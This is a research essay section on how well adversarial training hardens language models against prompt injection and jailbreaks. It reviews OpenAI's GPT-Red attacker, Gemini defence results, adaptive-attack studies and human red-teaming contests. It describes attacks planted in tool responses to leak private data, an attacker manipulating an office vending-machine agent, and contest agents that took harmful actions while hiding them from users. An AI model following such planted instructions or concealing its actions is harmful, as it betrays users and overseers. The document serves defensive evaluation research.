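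The training schedule from the theory is also untested. The double-loop theorem calls for training the attacker to convergence after each small defender update, and none of these systems does that. AdvGRPO compared switching between players every ten steps with switching at every step, but both schedules give the attacker and defender equal numbers of steps. Average attack success on WildJailbreak was 21.8% and 22.9%, respectively, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

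## Evidence from production systems

Training against a learned attacker has made OpenAI's production models much harder to attack, but tests with the company's own attacker probably overstate the improvement. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the attack success rate fell by a factor of about 18 for in-house attacks and about 3 on an outside benchmark.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it with about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model used. OpenAI calls this the largest documented safety training run. GPT-Red is never deployed, which avoids the risk, raised in AdvGame, of giving users a model that can write attacks.

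Most of the training concerns prompt injection. The attacker may change one tool response, or a few files, that an outsider could plausibly control. Each round has five steps:

1. The training system picks a task, a defender, a goal such as leaking private data, and a place where the attacker can insert text.
2. The attacker tests attacks on the defender, sees how it reacts and revises them.
3. The attacker submits one final attack. It earns nothing if automated checks find that the attack breaks the rules.
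4. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing the task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The second step brings the attacker closer to a best response. When OpenAI tried this with an untrained attacker, revising one attack repeatedly worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts.

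A smaller experiment tested whether the attacker needs to learn. It used direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. One defender trained against a frozen attacker, another against a frozen attacker that could test and revise its attacks, and a third against an attacker that kept learning. The third defender improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

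This favours trained attackers more clearly than the academic comparisons did, but the test was not neutral. Of the six benchmarks OpenAI describes for direct injections, four contain only attacks from trained attackers, and a fifth contains some. These attacks probably resemble the ones the third defender had practised against more closely than the ones the other two had faced in training.

OpenAI also trained attackers against a fixed defender. It reports, without figures, that these attackers did well mainly against that defender, did worse against others, and were more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. When the attacker and defender were trained together, later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, old or new. If the players had been cycling, later attackers should have lost some of their ability to beat old defenders. All the players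 in this comparison came from one run, so it doesn't show how the attackers would do against unrelated models.

### Many defenders instead of one

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks. To fix this, OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack.

The toy game with two guards shows why this can help. Against the request guard alone, the attacker needs only planted instructions, which succeed 50% of the time. If it instead met each guard half the time and could find out which one it was facing, planted instructions alone would succeed 35% of the time on average. Choosing the right attack for each guard would raise that to 45%, which gives the attacker a reason to learn both attacks.

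To check for this effect, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tested the attacks that beat each defender against the other eight. Many didn't transfer well, so the attacker had adapted to its opponents. OpenAI gives no matching measurement for an attacker trained on one defender, so the size of the gain in diversity is unknown. Vinitsky and colleagues did the reverse, using a population of attackers to make a robot more robust.

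GPT-Red also worked outside its training scenarios, when OpenAI tested it on a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Part of that gap exists because GPT-Red could test its attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5, with no special training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, and did much better when it could query the defender.

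GPT-Red also attacked a real vending-machine business that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

### What GPT-5.6 resisted

Once GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Weaker precursors had already supplied attacks for several earlier models. The main results for GPT-5.6 are:

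| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain withheld from training | Mainly GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| New attacks on the contest scenarios | GPT-Red | Under 4% succeeded |
| Direct prompt injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| Attacks from the 2025 contest | People | None succeeded, after correcting one misgraded case |

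The withheld domain was agentic coding, in which the model works with files and software tools. OpenAI reports that the model's general capabilities didn't decline and that it didn't refuse legitimate requests more often.

OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the withheld stronger half. This test is demanding in one respect, because the model faces harder attacks than it trained on. GPT-5.6 largely withstood them, although a substantial share still succeeded. OpenAI notes that grading errors and ambiguous cases keep some scores below 100% for any model.

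But both halves came from the same attacker. If GPT-Red never writes a certain kind of attack, that kind is missing from both the training data and the test. Training on the weaker half is also the opposite of what worst-case theory recommends, which is training the defender against the attacker's best response.

GPT-Red learned through co-training, but GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from a finished GPT-Red. Training GPT-5.6 this way resembles the alternating scheme with very long phases, in which a defender can learn to beat one attacker without becoming robust to the next. In the test on contest scenarios, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise each attack, but its weights had been trained only against models up to GPT-5.5.

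The Go experiments show why this could matter. KataGo's updated version became vulnerable to the ring attacker again after researchers trained that attacker further. The equivalent test here would be to train GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6 and measure its success again. The published results are therefore a lower bound on what even this attacker could achieve.

The perfect score against human attacks avoids the problem of a shared attacker, but its weakness is that people wrote those attacks in 2025 for other models and nobody revised them to beat GPT-5.6.

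### Old attacks and adaptive attacks

Google DeepMind measured how misleading such a replay can be. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe training Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses, and also using reinforcement learning. They then replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks tuned against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

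New attacks tuned against Gemini 2.5 succeeded much more often. The next table gives success rates for attacks against the Flash versions of both models that tried to steal a passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Tool | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
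| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP and Actor Critic produce readable text, while Beam Search searches for effective strings of random tokens. Training nearly halved TAP's success rate for the tool covered in training but barely changed it for the other tool. TAP needed half as many queries to find its best calendar attack on Gemini 2.5 as on Gemini 2.0.

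The fall to 0% for Beam Search is harder to interpret. In an earlier test of eight defences against three attack methods, Shi and colleagues found that attacks tuned to the defended model did worse than transferred ones in 8 of 24 cases. They suspect that the defences weakened the signal that guides the search, as happened with the image classifiers that hid their gradients. Beam Search may have failed on Gemini 2.5 for the same reason.

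All three methods had also supplied attacks for training, so this test has the same limitation as GPT-Red's. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and call the protection against unknown attacks "unquantifiable". They recommend combining training with other safeguards. A warning placed after the untrusted text cut TAP's success on the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%, though they caution that the warning may be overfitted to this simple setting.

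*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested a wider range of published defences, 12 in all. The researchers chose an attack suited to each defence and gave it plenty of compute. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

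Three of the defences relied on training against attacks. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against one, MetaSecAlign, 2% of the time, but an adaptive search raised this to 96%. Reinforcement learning produced attacks that beat the other two every time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that the attacks need to adapt during training.

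Training against adaptive attacks isn't sufficient, however. Another defence, Data Sentinel, used a min-max objective to train a detector against such attacks, and its developers reported that it missed almost none. Nasr and colleagues' learned attacker bypassed it in every case. This suggests, on a small scale, that co-training can leave gaps, because min-max training prepares the defender only for attacks that its training opponent can find. None of the 12 defences had been trained against an attacker on the scale of GPT-Red, so the results don't show how GPT-5.6 would perform against the same attacks.

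Nasr and colleagues also compared attackers on a subset of their scenarios. Their automated search succeeded in 69% of them and human attackers in 100%, so the search fell at least 31 percentage points short of a best response. This does not necessarily contradict GPT-Red's large lead over humans, because the two comparisons count human success differently. Nasr and colleagues count a scenario as broken if any of the more than 500 contest participants broke it, while OpenAI uses the average success of human attacks. The best human attacker is the more relevant comparison for a developer worried about the worst case.

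### What contests add

The contest by Dziemian and colleagues shows how much the worst case can differ from the average. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that an AI agent would read. The 13 models tested included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios, and both it and its US counterpart received the full data.

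In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The concealment requirement lowers these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those.

Even the most robust model looks weaker when we count scenarios instead of attempts. Attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of working attacks. These successes may not all reflect new weaknesses, since attackers could reuse a successful idea with small changes and the analysis removed only exact duplicates.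 One group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

The contest also shows why the choice of training opponents matters. The 44 attacks in the benchmark that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44–81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten one of the weakest models, Qwen3 VL, never succeeded against Opus. An attacker trained only on weak defenders could therefore have a high success rate and still reveal little about a strong defender. This supports OpenAI's decision to include its most robust models among GPT-Red's opponents.

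In the contest, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often, 16.2% of the time, against agents that operate a computer through screenshots. Shi and colleagues had mostly tested Gemini on text and had named images as an area for future work. They tested a different version of Gemini 2.5, but the contest result fits the concern that robustness may not extend to settings the developer's attacks didn't cover.

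These rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages real attackers usually lack. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't adjust to the agent's response within a conversation. Most of the models also ran with reasoning turned off, and turning it on made the one model tested both ways somewhat more robust.

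### Inside and outside attackers on the same models

Two recent OpenAI models have undergone both in-house and outside tests. The outside test comes from Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, and uses 1,810 attacks selected from its contests in early 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the figures. The name of the earlier model in the in-house test comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

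| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, success per attempt | Gray Swan's attacks, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because an attacker with 15 attempts has more chances to succeed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the outside figures would correspond to about 2.1% per attempt for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6% for GPT-6 Astra. By this rough estimate, outside attacks worked less often than GPT-Red's against Sol but almost three times as often against Astra. Because some scenarios are easier to attack than others, the true average per attempt is higher than this estimate, and correcting for that would widen the gap for Astra.

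One explanation is that Astra, which OpenAI also trained with the GPT-Red approach, has become better at resisting GPT-Red in particular. Another is that Gray Swan selected attacks that had already worked on some model, so its benchmark contains a larger share of difficult cases. The tests also use different scenarios. OpenAI could separate these explanations by running GPT-Red on Gray Swan's scenarios with the same number of attempts.

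The outside benchmark isn't a worst-case test either, because it is a fixed list of attacks that nobody tuned to Astra. Gray Swan also gives developers the attacks that beat their own models, so a test like this stays independent only if the developer keeps those attacks out of training.

In-house and outside tests don't always differ in this direction. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but it scored between two earlier Claude models on coding and computer-use safety tests. A model's rank can therefore depend on which attacks the tester chose.

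Multi-turn attacks may be a larger gap. According to VentureBeat, the testing company Promptfoo found that jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in multi-turn conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks than on other prompt injections.

For jailbreaks, OpenAI's newer tests address part of this problem. Half the prompts in its fixed tests of Astra came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. In its multi-turn tests, the attackers were also new to the defender, and Astra counted as safe only if it withstood every attempt within a given budget. This is closer to a worst-case measure than an average over attempts is. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models in both tests.

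Further training will also require new attackers. OpenAI has retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them, and Astra now resists 99.99% of the direct attacks in OpenAI's in-house test, so it has little left to learn from those attacks.
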